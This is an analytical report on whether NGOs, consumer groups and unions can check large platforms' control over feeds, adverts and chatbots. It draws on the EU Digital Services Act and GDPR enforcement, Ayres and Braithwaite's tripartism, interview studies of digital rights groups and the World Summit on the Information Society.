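# Can NGOs and civil society counterbalance platform power over AI-mediated services?

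## Platforms, civil society and the idea of a counterweight

A few companies run the feeds, search engines, advertising systems and chatbots through which much of the public gets its information and a growing share of its services. Economists and lawyers usually look to competitors and the state to restrain companies of that size. Civil society, meaning organisations outside the state and business that act on a public cause, might also restrain them. Non-governmental organisations (NGOs), consumer associations, unions and research collectives have sued the companies, complained about them to regulators, tested their software from outside and campaigned against their policies. Scholars and campaigners disagree about how much this has changed what the companies do.

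In 2025, Instagram had a setting for users who wanted to see posts from friends instead of posts chosen by Meta's software. Bits of Freedom (2025), a Dutch digital rights NGO, complained that Meta had hidden the setting behind a logo, that users who chose it lost direct access to their messages, and that the app returned to Meta's own feed the next time they opened it. Users could keep switching back or hope that a regulator would step in. They could also leave, but their friends would still be on Instagram, and the next app would probably make its money the same way. The NGO sued in the Netherlands, and a judge ordered Meta to preserve users' choice. This is some reason to take civil society seriously as a check on Meta, though the order covered only one setting on two apps in one country.

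### What platform power consists of

A platform is a company's online service that determines what large numbers of people see, buy or hear. In an AI-mediated service, an automated system selects, ranks, removes or generates what the user receives. Nearly all large platforms now work this way. Platform power is the company's control over that system and over the evidence of how it behaves.

Ranking is the most familiar part of platform power. A recommender system is the software that chooses and orders the items in a feed. A company that controls the ranking has little need to ban posts, because almost nobody reads a post in four-hundredth place. Revenue also affects the order. Meta earns most from a feed that it can fill with adverts matched to each user's interests and behaviour, and Bits of Freedom gave this as the reason for the half-hidden setting.

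In the United States, platforms have constitutional protection when they rank content, delete posts or suspend accounts. Dawood (2025), in *First Amendment Governance*, reads the Supreme Court's majority opinion in Moody v. NetChoice (2024) as likening a curated feed to a newspaper editor's choices, which the First Amendment protects from government interference. This makes users safer from the state but does not protect them from the platforms' own decisions.

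Advertising delivery is harder to see. An advertiser describes an audience or a topic, and the platform's software picks who sees the advert. People who are never shown a job advert have no way of knowing it existed.

A search engine that returns ten links shows the user how it ranked them. The newest services, chatbots and AI summaries, merge their sources into one text. In *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part*, Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) points out that this makes it harder for readers to tell what the system put first. The Berlin research group AlgorithmWatch warned in *Happy Birthday, Digital Services Act!* that summaries above the search results discourage people from clicking through to the newspapers that did the reporting.

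The companies also hold the data that outsiders would need to check their other kinds of control. AlgorithmWatch reported that X refused to supply data for an investigation into services that make fake nude images of real people. It borrowed a comparison from the research scientist Philipp Lorenz-Spreen, who likened the situation to studying climate change when only the fossil fuel companies have the emissions figures. Control of the data protects the other kinds of control, since an outsider who cannot measure a fault will struggle to prove it to a judge or a journalist.

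### Who belongs to civil society

Siapera and Farries (2025), in *Platform governance and civil society organisations*, include in civil society NGOs, grassroots movements, professional associations, trade unions, advocacy groups and community networks, and warn against treating them as one body with one interest. An NGO is a formally constituted group with its own staff, funders and legal personality. Legal personality is often what allows a group to appear in court under its own name.

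Litigating NGOs such as Bits of Freedom use that standing to challenge breaches that affect many people, in cases whose outcome will bind the company towards all of them. Research groups such as AlgorithmWatch mostly produce evidence for others to use, by testing systems from outside or requesting data. Consumer bodies have large memberships and long experience of mass claims. For example, the Dutch Consumentenbond's page titled *Facebook* invites users to join, for free, a collective privacy claim that seeks compensation and an end to the practice.

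Unlike these groups, unions have members who do work that the company needs, such as content moderation or delivery, and who can stop doing it. Grassroots groups often have no staff or legal form, but may still matter a good deal inside a particular service. The volunteers who moderate Reddit's forums write and enforce the rules of their own communities, and some of them, in a description that Dawood quotes, put in "dozens of hours a week". Their role in those communities does not necessarily give them influence over Reddit itself.

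### Where the idea of a counterweight comes from

*The Essential Galbraith* (Galbraith, 2001) reprints the chapter of *American Capitalism* (1952) that gave economics the term "countervailing power". Economists of the time expected competition to restrain companies, because a manufacturer who overcharged would lose customers to one who did not. Galbraith thought this no longer described industries with three or four giant sellers and an unspoken agreement not to compete on price. He argued that restraint there came from the people who bought from the giants or sold to them.

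Galbraith's clearest example was steel. In the early 1920s American steelworkers still had a twelve-hour day and a seventy-two-hour week, with a twenty-four-hour shift every fortnight when the shifts changed. A single worker could not bargain over these hours. The companies' power gave workers a reason to organise for protection, and a successful union could also win a share of the profits. Large retail chains likewise countered their suppliers' power, forcing down prices by threatening to take their orders elsewhere. Galbraith therefore held that such power generally creates its own opposition, though he was careful to list exceptions.

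Galbraith's exceptions to countervailing power are relevant to platforms. Countervailing power needs a minimum capacity to organise, which small housebuilders, in his example, never had. It also fails when demand is so strong that a seller can easily lose any one customer. A platform with hundreds of millions of users is always in roughly that position. Its users are scattered and pay no fee that they could withhold. An NGO acting for them has no labour or orders to withhold, and it gets no share of the platform's profits if it wins, so it also lacks the incentive that drew steelworkers into a union. Any leverage it has must come from elsewhere, chiefly the law and public opinion. Galbraith himself regarded support for countervailing power as perhaps the federal government's main domestic task in peacetime.

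Forty-five years later, Mathews described NGOs as a power in their own right in *Power Shift* (1997), a Foreign Affairs essay. Her best evidence was the climate treaty concluded around the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio. Environmental groups had set the goal of an agreement before governments were ready for one, drafted much of its content, and sat on national delegations. The island state of Vanuatu handed its delegation over to a London-based NGO. Negotiators finished the treaty in sixteen months, despite opposition from the United States, Russia and Saudi Arabia. Mathews attributed the rise of NGOs mainly to cheap computing and telecommunications, which had broken governments' monopoly on information and allowed small groups to coordinate across borders.

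That explanation fits less well today, because NGOs now reach the public largely through feeds and search results controlled by the companies they criticise, whereas the networks that made them strong in the 1990s had no obvious owner. Bush and Hadden (2025), in *The End of the Age of NGOs?*, argue that states have since taken back much of the power that Mathews described. Mathews herself called NGOs special interests, though ones without a profit motive, and thought that the most capable often suffered most from tunnel vision.

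By the early 2000s, governments had begun to give civil society a formal place in discussions of the internet. At the United Nations' World Summit on the Information Society, held in two phases in 2003 and 2005, states, companies and civil society were supposed to meet as equals. According to Siapera and Farries, civil society groups in practice often had only observer status and saw their contributions end up in annexes.

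*The platform governance triangle* (Gorwa, 2019) places the three parties at the corners of a diagram adapted from work by the political scientists Abbott and Snidal on the regulation of multinational companies. Gorwa used it to map the voluntary codes and informal arrangements that governed online content in Europe, according to which parties were involved in each. He asked what made such arrangements succeed, and pointed to the parties' competence, their contest over who counts as legitimate, and the power each has over the others. The diagram can mislead because its corners look equal. Siapera and Farries stress Gorwa's own observation that civil society's role is marginal and that the other parties often use it to make their decisions look respectable.

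Dawood has revived the older vocabulary with the word "countervailance", which she uses for a mix of measures that would reduce the imbalance between platforms and their users. She includes civil society in the mix but expects modest results: users "would still very much be at the mercy of the platforms". In the rest of this report, a counterweight has to meet a stricter test. It must be able to make a platform change its conduct against the platform's own preference, and to make the change last, so a group that a company consults but ignores does not qualify.

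### The minimum of EU law

Most of the legal leverage that civil society has over platforms comes from two EU laws. The Digital Services Act (DSA) of 2022 sets rules for online services in general and keeps the strictest for platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, a threshold that appears in the European Commission's *Digital Services Act keeping us safe online* (2025). Once the Commission has placed a service in this tier, the company has four months to comply with the extra duties. Olaizola Rosenblat sets these out in an article on the newest entrants, among them ChatGPT. The company must

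- assess the systemic risks that its service creates, and reduce them;
- submit to a yearly independent audit, by auditors that it selects itself;
- open internal data to vetted researchers, whom a regulator has approved;
- offer at least one version of its recommender system that does not rely on profiling the user;
- publish a searchable record of the adverts it runs;
- report twice a year on its content moderation.

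The Commission supervises these very large services and can fine a company up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover. National regulators, called Digital Services Coordinators, handle most of the rest. Users can complain to their national regulator, go to an out-of-court settlement body or claim compensation. According to the European Commission, representative organisations can defend users' rights in large-scale breaches. A group can also go straight to a national court, which *Ineffective by design* (Fabbri, 2026) discusses as private enforcement of the DSA. The law is vaguer about other roles for civil society. It provides for groups to help monitor compliance, contribute to codes of conduct and advise the Commission, but Siapera and Farries note that it does not mandate any of this.

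The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, governs the use of personal data. Feeds and targeted adverts rely on this data, so a ruling on what a company may collect or combine can indirectly affect how feeds are ranked. Anyone who believes a company has misused their data may complain, free of charge, to the data protection authority of the country where they live or work, or where the breach took place. They may ask a non-profit body to complain for them, and member states may allow such a body to do so without any individual's instruction.

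If a complaint concerns a company whose main EU office is in another country, that country's data protection authority leads the investigation and sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned, which have four weeks to object. If they cannot agree, the European Data Protection Board, made up of the national authorities, settles the dispute with a binding decision. The lead authority can order the company to stop using the data and can fine it up to €20 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A complainant who hears nothing for three months may take the authority to court. Most of the large platforms have their EU base in Ireland, so the Irish authority often handles complaints from Vienna or Warsaw, and an NGO's success depends partly on how quickly and willingly that authority works.

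### How to tell whether it worked

Campaigners and companies both have reasons to announce victories early. A ladder of four steps helps to compare cases that would otherwise look alike:

1. A problem gets public attention.
2. A rule or order follows.
3. The product changes.
4. The change lasts and spreads beyond one country.

A campaign can stall between any two of these steps. An obligation may achieve little, as with the DSA's risk assessments. Companies filed their first reports as required, but AlgorithmWatch found that these were out of date and contained little information. A campaign can also skip a step. If a company gives way to bad publicity before any regulator has acted, nothing in law prevents it from reversing the change later. A change can also last without spreading, as when a court secures it permanently for users in one country but the old design remains in neighbouring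 countries.

Credit for a change is harder to assign than position on the ladder. Companies often redesign their products and seldom give their real reasons, regulators open cases on their own initiative, and an NGO that has complained for years will naturally credit itself with the result. The strongest evidence of NGO influence comes from cases in which the company resisted in public or in court and then gave way.

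Views on whether civil society can check the platforms fall into roughly three camps. Some hold that it can, provided that the law gives it information, a role in decisions and the right to sue, which theorists of regulation call tripartism. Others, including Siapera and Farries, think that the groups are too weak, and too dependent on the governments and companies they watch, to do much more than make the present order look respectable. A third camp worries that NGOs are unelected and, where they have influence, answer more to their funders and causes than to the public.

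## The case that civil society can check platforms

Optimists about civil society argue that a regulator and a company left alone together tend to go wrong in predictable ways, and that a third party with the right legal powers can correct this. The argument does not require NGOs to be powerful. Its fullest version predates platforms and concerns factories, nursing homes and workplace safety. In *Responsive Regulation*, Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) asked how officials could work closely with an industry without ending up serving it. They had published the core of their answer, which they called tripartism, a year earlier in the article *Tripartism* (1991).

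### The regulator and the firm

Ayres and Braithwaite began with a game that the political scientist John Scholz had devised for pollution control. A factory emits sulphur, and the rulebook prescribes a particular piece of cleaning equipment. The agency can be flexible, overlooking technical violations while the factory finds its own way to cut pollution, or it can enforce every rule to the letter. The factory can make an honest effort or evade. Scholz's hypothetical annual payoffs are these:

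| | Agency is flexible | Agency enforces to the letter |
|---|---|---|
| Factory makes an honest effort | 100 tons removed, factory pays $2m | 125 tons removed, factory pays $4m |
| Factory evades | 50 tons removed, factory pays $1m | 75 tons removed, factory pays $3m |

Whatever the other side does, the factory saves $1 million by evading and the agency gains 25 tons by enforcing strictly. But if both do so, they get 75 tons for $3 million, when they could have had 100 tons for $2 million. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

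If the two sides meet every year, they can sustain cooperation through tit-for-tat, in which each cooperates until the other cheats, retaliates, and forgives when the other cooperates again. Let T be the payoff from cheating a cooperative partner, R the payoff from mutual cooperation, P from mutual hostility and S from being cheated. Tit-for-tat works only if the weight that each side puts on the next round exceeds both (T − R)/(T − P) and (T − R)/(R − S). In the sulphur example, each fraction equals one half for both the factory and the agency. Each must therefore value next year's result at more than half of this year's, a weight that already allows for the chance that they never meet again.

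Cooperation therefore grows where the same people expect to keep dealing with each other. Braithwaite and Peter Grabosky had seen signs of this in an earlier study of 96 Australian regulatory agencies. The agencies were less inclined to prosecute when they oversaw few companies in a single industry, sent the same inspectors each time, and had recruited many of those inspectors from the industry.

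Corruption also flourishes when the same people deal with each other repeatedly. An inspector and a manager who meet every month can sound each other out slowly, and a bribe is worth more to both if they can repeat it. Anyone looking for corruption in a police force starts with the vice squad, which deals with the same offenders for years, rather than the burglary detectives. Agencies usually protect themselves by rotating inspectors or binding them with detailed rules, but rotation makes the two sides strangers again, and detailed rules leave no room for a sensible deal. The European Commission is in a similar position with very large services, because it supervises a short list of companies in one industry that submit new risk assessments every year.

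### Why some capture is welcome

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the industry it should control. Ayres and Braithwaite represent it as α, the weight from 0 to 1 that an agency gives the firm's interests as opposed to the public's. At 0 the agency considers only the public's interests, and at 1 it wants whatever the firm wants. Lobbying raises α, and they treat bribery as one form of lobbying.

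The effect of capture depends on whether the agency and the factory were cooperating beforehand. If they were, a captured agency may stay friendly while the factory goes back to evasion. Ayres and Braithwaite call this inefficient capture, and on Scholz's figures the public loses 50 tons a year so that the factory can save $1 million. If the two sides were already fighting, the agency may give up while the evasion continues. Ayres and Braithwaite call this zero-sum capture because the firm gains at everyone else's expense, though they suspect the public usually loses more than the firm gains.

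They also welcome a kind of capture that can end the fighting. An agency that gives some weight to the factory's costs has less reason to demand the prescribed equipment from a manager who has already cut emissions another way. A manager who can count on that has reason to make an honest effort. The agency's original goal left out the firm's welfare, so a little sympathy for the firm brings that goal closer to the welfare of everyone. At α = ½, the agency counts both sides equally.

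It is difficult to stop there. Suppose that each side scores the four outcomes 4, 3, 2 and 1. The agency stops squeezing a cooperative firm once 4 − 3α falls below 3, and it stops punishing a cheat once 1 + 3α rises above 2. Both happen when α passes one third. With these payoffs, lobbying that stops the agency from squeezing cooperative firms also stops it from punishing cheats, and a firm that can choose will then cheat. With other payoffs the two thresholds can differ, and either may come first.

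Ayres and Braithwaite rely partly on professional culture to discipline inspectors. Colleagues should look down equally on an inspector who harasses a cooperative firm and one who lets a cheat go, and they should condemn a bribe even when it happens to produce a good result. Culture is a weak defence against rich companies, so Ayres and Braithwaite add a third player.

### What the third player changes

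Tripartism gives a public interest group access to everything the regulator sees, a place in the negotiations between the regulator and the firm, and the power to sue or prosecute under the same law and on the same terms as the regulator.

The right to sue makes a captured regulator less valuable to the firm. If the agency ignores a breach, a group with this right can take the firm to court and embarrass the officials who did nothing. Suppose five groups hold the right and each costs as much to win over as the agency. The firm must then pay six times as much for the same gain from cheating. It must also win over all six, since a single group that refuses can sue and waste the money spent on the others. Ayres and Braithwaite suggest that a company would be foolish to offer a bribe to Ralph Nader, the American consumer campaigner.

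Information keeps the group from attacking the wrong firms. In the game, a group that cannot tell honest firms from cheats does best by treating every firm as a cheat, which punishes honest firms and weakens their reason to be honest.

The seat at the table matters because deals are hard to reopen. An agency and a firm may agree on a pollution plan, and the firm may invest in it, before an environmental group hears of the plan and protests until the agency demands more. The firm then pays twice, whereas a group that took part in the negotiations could have objected before the firm spent the money. The seat would be worth little without the right to sue, since the agency and the firm could ignore the group. But Ayres and Braithwaite expected groups with all three powers to go to court only as a last resort, much as regulators do.

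The third player also helps a regulator who wants to be firm. An official who fines a company can truthfully tell its managers that the group would have sued otherwise, and so stay on working terms with them. Braithwaite has since argued more bluntly on his website that without a third party, regulation "will be captured and corrupted by money power".

The evidence in the book is suggestive at best. Ayres and Braithwaite drew on a study by Joseph Rees of American workplaces where joint committees of managers and workers took over much of the safety inspection. The programme's designers estimated that enforcing the official rules could prevent only 40 to 60 per cent of the injuries that led to lost working time. The committees settled most problems by agreement, whether or not a rule covered them. In serious disputes, managers sometimes just announced what the rules required, and the workers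 gave way.

But Scholz also found, across thirty-four states, that safety enforcement was less effective where labour was more involved. Ayres and Braithwaite replied that he had measured involvement by the number of complaints per worker, and that poor enforcement may well have caused the complaints. The objection is fair, but it leaves tripartism without much direct support, and they described their own case for it as purely theoretical.

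### Who watches the group

A group with power becomes worth capturing, and so does any body appointed to watch it. Ayres and Braithwaite instead borrowed an idea from economics. A market with only one or two sellers can still have low prices if a newcomer could easily enter and undercut them. In the same way, a group will stay honest if its leaders know that rivals could replace them. Members must therefore be able to read what their representatives agreed to, and the state should be ready to give a group's seat to a rival if the group loses its following.

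This does not require mass participation. The authors pictured long periods of apathy, broken now and then by a scandal and a change of leadership. Braithwaite once headed the Australian Federation of Consumer Organisations, which could afford to fill seats on only about fifty of the committees that wrote the country's product standards. It declined seats on some of the others but asked for their drafts and minutes. Those committees knew that it could turn up later, and the Australian standards body had reason to warn it early about safety questions.

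The analogy only partly holds for platforms. Ayres and Braithwaite wanted the state to deny these powers to groups that are not democratically run. A consumer association with voting members could meet that test, but a small research group with a director and a few grants could not, however good its work. Entry is also expensive where collecting evidence requires engineers, so a group that became too lenient with platforms might keep its seat for years before another could challenge it.

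### Fire alarms and allies abroad

An outside group may be useful even if it has no part in decisions, because it finds problems. McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, made this argument about the United States Congress, which cannot easily tell whether an agency is following its wishes. Congress could use "police patrols", in which its own staff continually check the agency's work, or "fire alarms", in which affected people complain through set procedures and Congress responds. They thought fire alarms more efficient, since private parties do the looking, and they denied that a legislature relying on them had abandoned oversight.

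The comparison suits platforms fairly well. No regulator can watch every user's feed, but any Instagram user could notice that the app had gone back to Meta's own feed, which is what Bits of Freedom complained about. The comparison works less well for faults that individual users can't see, such as an advert they were never shown.

An alarm also works only if someone responds to it. Hall and Miler (2008) observed that complaints sometimes have an effect only when individual legislators step in, and that scholars knew far less about when legislators do so than about the complaint procedures. Tripartism goes further, because a group with the right to sue can act when no official does.

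Groups whose own authorities will not listen can pass their evidence to allies abroad. The allies press their own governments or an international body, which then presses the government that refused to listen. The political scientists Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink described this process in *Activists Beyond Borders* (1998) and called it the boomerang. According to *Inverting the Boomerang* (2017), international NGOs that are stuck at the international level sometimes start the campaign themselves and bring in local groups afterwards.

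Groups can use the same route against a company. A group in a country whose regulator has no hold over Google or Meta can send its evidence to an NGO in the EU, where the law allows fines based on worldwide turnover. But a European order binds the company in Europe and may not change anything in the country where the complaint began. Supplying the evidence is also getting harder. Hall, Reiners and colleagues (2025) report in *Challenges and Opportunities for Transnational Advocacy* that 130 countries restrict NGOs' access to foreign funding, which many groups outside Europe would need to collect evidence.

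### When a breach stops paying

Some simple arithmetic shows how small groups might influence very large companies. Suppose that a breach of the law would earn a company an amount G. Let p be the chance that somebody finds the breach and pursues it, q the chance that a court or regulator then acts, and L the company's loss if one does. A company that cares only about money complies when

p × q × L > G

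In an illustration with invented figures, a company with a turnover of €100 billion earns €50 million from the breach. The DSA caps fines at 6 per cent of turnover, so the company could lose up to €6 billion, though actual fines may be lower.

| Situation | p | q | L | Expected loss | Company's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the regulator looks for breaches | 0.05 | 0.1 | €6bn | €30m | Breach |
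| Outside groups look as well | 0.2 | 0.1 | €6bn | €120m | Comply |
| Every breach comes to light, but authorities hardly ever act | 1 | 0.005 | €6bn | €30m | Breach |
| Every breach comes to light, but the loss is small | 1 | 0.1 | €100m | €10m | Breach |

The law, the penalty and the authorities' readiness to act are the same in the first two rows. The company switches to complying because its chance of being pursued rises from one in twenty to one in five. Breaking the law stops being worthwhile once that chance reaches a little over 8 per cent, so the groups can miss most breaches and still deter the company. This is the best arithmetical reason for optimism, because small organisations can afford to find and report breaches.

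The last two rows show the limits. If q falls below about 0.8 per cent, the company does better to break the law even if every breach is exposed. If L is smaller than G, it does better to break the law even if punishment is certain. The three terms multiply, so a group that doubles p has no net effect if q halves in the meantime.

A right to sue raises q. If a regulator and a court each have an independent 10 per cent chance of acting, the chance that at least one acts is 19 per cent. Even with p back at 0.05, the expected loss then rises from €30 million to €57 million, and the company complies without any more breaches being found.

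Delay makes the groups' cases a weaker deterrent. If the breach earns €50 million a year and the case lasts five years, the company collects €250 million before anyone stops it, so the expected loss of €120 million no longer deters it.

Paying platform NGOs when they win could raise p further, because unlike Galbraith's steelworkers, they get no share of the profits. Braithwaite (2005), in *Responsive Regulation and Developing Economies*, suggested a fee for anyone who brings a successful private prosecution in countries with weak regulators.

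Not every company calculates in this way. Ayres and Braithwaite noted that some break a law because they do not know about it, think it is a bad law, or are badly run. A complaint that explains the problem may be enough to make a company comply if it did not know about the law. A company that objects to the law on principle may keep breaking it even when doing so costs it money.

### The objection that groups have ends of their own

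The inequality represents an outside group only by its effect on p and q, but real groups also have interests of their own. *Self-interest and responsive regulation*, a critique of the 1992 book, argues that Ayres and Braithwaite did not take the many subtle influences of interest groups seriously enough, and that their reforms are therefore unlikely to make regulation serve the general welfare. *Empowering Stakeholders* draws on the sociology of interest groups and similarly concludes that reformers have oversold the idea of empowering stakeholders. It recommends trying collaboration one facility at a time, among people who already share some interests and whose representatives answer to them. A platform with hundreds of millions of users is a very different setting.

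Ayres and Braithwaite had dealt with much of this in the book itself. They looked for groups whose interests were opposed to the regulated firm's and strong enough to justify close attention, and never assumed that these groups would be selfless. They suggested that the best watchdog over car quality might be the trade association of car rental firms, and that flour millers might be the best at exposing a cosy arrangement that kept wheat prices high. Their "public interest groups" therefore include bodies that this report would not count as civil society.

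They took zealotry more seriously, since a group that lives by confrontation may prefer a dramatic defeat to a useful settlement. They argued that groups settle for symbolic victories when officials keep them away from real ones, and that a group that expects to negotiate again next year has a reason to be reasonable. They cited the Australian and Swedish trade union confederations, which in their view seldom gave up practical gains for gestures. If a group did demand too much, they reckoned, the firm would be demanding too little, and the result would still be closer to the law than a deal between the firm and the regulator alone, unless the group had as much power as the firm and its demands exceeded the legal standard by more than twice as much as the firm's fell short. A group that went to court would also have to convince a judge.

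This answers the charge of zealotry better than the charge of self-interest. Both of Ayres and Braithwaite's examples are national union confederations with mass membership and a long future to protect. The political scientist Joel Rogers, whom they cite in support, thought that weak groups behave recklessly because they may not have a future, and an NGO that lives from one grant to the next resembles his weak groups more than it resembles a Swedish union. Ayres and Braithwaite also admitted that groups can collude. They wrote that a consumer seat on Australia's car industry authority could not have been expected to stop unions and manufacturers from jointly securing high tariffs at car buyers' expense.

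### Why supporters see tripartism in the DSA

Many supporters of the DSA think it depends on outside groups. In *Who speaks and who is heard?*, Correia de Carvalho and Griffin name Martin Husovec, Suzanne Vergnolle and Niklas Eder among the independent experts who consider civil society participation crucial to the law's ability to hold companies accountable and address social harms. Vergnolle's title refers to using "collective intelligence" in enforcement, and Eder's to a "virtuous loop" in risk assessment.

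The argument starts from the breadth of the DSA's duty to assess and reduce systemic risks. The duty covers fundamental rights, elections, public health, the protection of minors and other areas, and the DSA leaves wide room for argument about what counts as a risk or as enough reduction. The company answers these questions first, and the Commission reviews its answers. Without anyone else involved, the two settle between them what the law requires, as the players do in Scholz's game. Ayres and Braithwaite proposed leaving regulators this sort of discretion and using outside groups, rather than detailed rules, to prevent its abuse. According to Correia de Carvalho and Griffin, civil society can bring evidence that the company and the Commission lack, propose other solutions and scrutinise both of them.

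Supporters can also point to a version of each tripartite power. Published reports and researcher access supply information, and complaints and lawsuits give groups some power to enforce. Groups have something like a seat at the table because they may help draft codes of conduct, and because the DSA's preamble says companies should consult civil society when they assess risks. The law also lets national regulators certify organisations as trusted flaggers, whose reports of illegal content platforms must handle first.

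Each of these falls short of the original definition. Ayres and Braithwaite wanted the group to see everything the regulator sees, whereas the DSA gives vetted researchers access to internal data for their research. They wanted the group to take part in negotiations between the regulator and the company, which a sentence in the DSA's preamble does not guarantee. They also wanted it to have the same standing to enforce as the regulator, but only the Commission can fine a company for neglecting systemic risks. The DSA is better described as a partial tripartism, in which the groups have a limited form of all three powers.

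People who work with the law seem to have recognised which of the powers matters most. Correia de Carvalho and Griffin convened 14 researchers, activists, journalists and NGO staff in Paris in April 2025, and held 21 further interviews. Participants rated lobbying the companies as their least useful method, and many put their hopes in strategic litigation, meaning lawsuits chosen to change a practice for everyone. The sample is small and made up of people already committed to the work, but the ranking is what Ayres and Braithwaite's theory would predict. Participants also generally thought that groups could best influence what counts as a systemic risk while enforcement was still new, and that this opportunity was already shrinking.

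## The case that civil society is too weak and too dependent

Tripartism needs a third party with the resources to challenge powerful opponents and its own reasons to do so. Pessimists doubt that existing civil society groups meet these conditions. Many depend on one grant after another, attend meetings that regulators or companies convene, and face opponents with far more lawyers and engineers. Some pessimists argue that even more money would not solve the problem, because groups that ask for better platforms help make the platforms' power acceptable.

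### Critics inside the system

Siapera and Farries lean towards this harsher view, basing it on lectures that the French philosopher Michel Foucault gave in the late 1970s. Foucault saw a liberal state as one that tries to govern as little as possible while keeping markets open and the population secure. Voluntary groups take on work that such a state leaves undone, such as defending people's rights or helping those whom competition has harmed. These groups also criticise the state, but their criticism is part of how it governs, because a state that wants to limit itself needs critics to tell it where the limits lie.

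To get a problem addressed, a group must describe it in terms that officials and companies can act on. A group angry about a feed designed to hold people's attention may end up asking for a clearer settings menu. If the company agrees, it keeps its business model, and the group has in effect approved the result. According to Siapera and Farries, this can happen even to groups that sincerely oppose the market's hold on public life.

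Siapera and Farries' main example from the DSA is the trusted flagger. The state hands part of the search for illegal content to private organisations, and NGOs are the main applicants for the role. Siapera and Farries object that no national criteria explain how an applicant's donors or existing links with platforms affect its chances.

The theory is hard to test because it can explain either outcome. A group that fails was too weak, and a group that wins a reform has helped to steady the system. A lasting change that a platform made to its conduct against its will ought to count against the theory. The claim about legitimacy also needs evidence that voters, judges or officials trust the present arrangements more because NGOs take part in them. Siapera and Farries have better evidence for the more modest claim that groups wanting to resist the platforms run into practical obstacles.

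### What five insiders reported

In March and April 2024 the two authors interviewed one senior staff member from each of five leading digital rights groups in Europe, which defend human rights affected by communications technology. They compared the answers with the groups' websites and with the experience of one author, a former director of such a group who is still a senior fellow there.

The websites listed similar rights and made similar promises of independence, but the interviews revealed a disagreement that Siapera and Farries call "reform versus revolution". One informant compared the Commission's DSA staff to a new priesthood for whom NGOs were writing "illuminated manuscripts", and wanted governments to take over the platforms or break them up. Another ran a team that worked solely to dismantle the platforms' business model. Others asked for more transparent recommender systems,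 or lobbied companies directly because they thought the law could not secure every human rights standard. One had tried to raise race and gender in discussions of the DSA, but found officials more interested in audits.

Siapera and Farries place the five groups on a continuum because none sat squarely at either end. They see the groups' disagreement about the goal as a practical limit on what civil society can do, because it leads to scattered or conflicting demands. They also suspect that companies and regulators prefer to deal with the reformers, who threaten them less.

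Funding also limits NGOs. None of the five groups took money directly from platforms. Four said they would not, and the fifth had not decided but could imagine accepting about a tenth of its income from industry. They relied on members and on foundations, which have been moving from general support to grants for particular projects. One informant thought the search for income had influenced what NGOs asked for during the DSA negotiations. The DSA's rules on audits and data access gave civil society a role, and the informant suspected that some groups had mainly wanted "a piece of the pie". Supporters of tripartism value those same rules, which can be useful even if some groups had selfish reasons for wanting them.

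The third limit Siapera and Farries describe is NGOs' relations with the companies. Platforms invite NGO staff to private events, where former NGO colleagues now represent the company, and offer them research and help with publicity. They also steer debate towards technical detail that journalists won't cover. One informant knew of no group that could understand transparency reports about algorithms. That may well be true of most groups, but not of AlgorithmWatch, which tests such systems professionally. Platforms have also funded women's organisations that then called for scrapping end-to-end encryption in order to stop the spread of intimate images, even though domestic violence shelters rely on it to talk to victims safely.

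Two informants caught platforms using their groups' names. YouTube presented a civil society letter as if its signatories supported the company, and another large platform cited a group as an ally in the debate over the platform's legal liability. Both groups had to ask the companies to stop. These incidents support the point about legitimacy better than Foucault does, because a company would not use an NGO's name if it were worthless. They also suggest that NGOs can withhold something platforms value.

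### The World Summit as a precedent

Siapera and Farries cite the World Summit on the Information Society as an earlier case of promised partnership, in which civil society was only an observer. Under a rule governments adopted in July 2002, groups could attend public meetings and speak if the chair invited them and the meeting agreed. If too many asked to speak, they had to form blocs and choose a spokesperson.

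Cammaerts and Carpentier (2005), in *The Unbearable Lightness of Full Participation in a Global Context*, counted who came to the first phase. The number of civil society organisations rose from 102 at the opening preparatory meeting to 453 at the Geneva summit, where they accounted for about 3,200 of the 10,808 people present. But of the 595 organisations active at any stage, 230 came only to the summit, after most of the drafting had been done at the preparatory meetings. Just 40 attended throughout. African groups made up about 40 per cent of the organisations that had shown an interest but 17 per cent of those that became active. Most of the African groups that reached Geneva, one of Europe's most expensive cities, sent one person, while European and North American groups usually sent two or three.

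Cammaerts and Carpentier assessed civil society's role at the summit using the political theorist Carole Pateman's distinction between partial participation, in which the parties influence one another but one keeps the final say, and full participation, in which they have equal power over the outcome. They concluded that the summit had given civil society more access and led governments to consult it more, but that the balance of power was too uneven for this to count as participation.

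The groups' own view was more mixed. In their joint statement after the second phase, *Much more could have been achieved* (2005), they complained that nearly every mention of their participation in the final texts came with the phrase "in their respective roles and responsibilities", which let governments keep public policy to themselves. But they also listed what four years of pressure had won. They had gained the right to speak in official sessions and eventually to watch the drafting, and they had written much of a UN working group's report. The summit had also created the Internet Governance Forum, a UN discussion meeting they had been requesting since 2003.

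In December 2025, governments gave the Internet Governance Forum a permanent mandate, according to *WSIS+20 Reaffirms Multistakeholder Governance and a Lasting IGF* (Rosas, 2025). But the forum cannot make rules, and civil society groups had wanted more than a place for dialogue. The same UN review set up a dialogue among governments in which others may take part. Global Partners Digital (2025), an NGO that followed the negotiations, reports that how this will work has not been settled.

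The precedent has its own limits as a guide to platforms. Burch (2024), who helped to coordinate civil society's proposals in Geneva, recalls that private companies were observers too. The summit therefore shows how NGOs fared against governments, but little about how they fare against companies. The Internet Governance Project (2025), a research group that argued for ending the summit process altogether, even counts civil society among the winners. In its account, engineers and other private actors were already running the internet by 2000, governments used the summit to try to take control, and NGOs helped to stop them. They did so alongside the United States, European governments and the industry, a far stronger coalition than any that now confronts the platforms. The summit also gave no one a right to sue, so it tested only the seat at the table, which Ayres and Braithwaite thought worth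 little on its own.

### Few companies, many users

The economist Mancur Olson explained the weakness of large groups without any theory of the state. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), he argued that people who share an interest often fail to act on it, because each of them will enjoy the benefit whether or not they helped to win it. If a campaign costs C, and one member would gain V from its success, that member has reason to pay for it alone only if

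V > C

Suppose a new rule would cost each of three platforms €100 million a year and be worth €2 a year to each of 300 million users (the figures are invented). The users have twice as much at stake, €600 million against €300 million. If a campaign on either side costs €1 million, any one platform would pay for the whole campaign against the rule, because defeating it would save that platform €100 million a year. No user would spend €1 million to gain €2. The users could split the cost at a third of a cent each, but each would do slightly better by leaving it to the others, and collecting such small sums would cost more than it raised.

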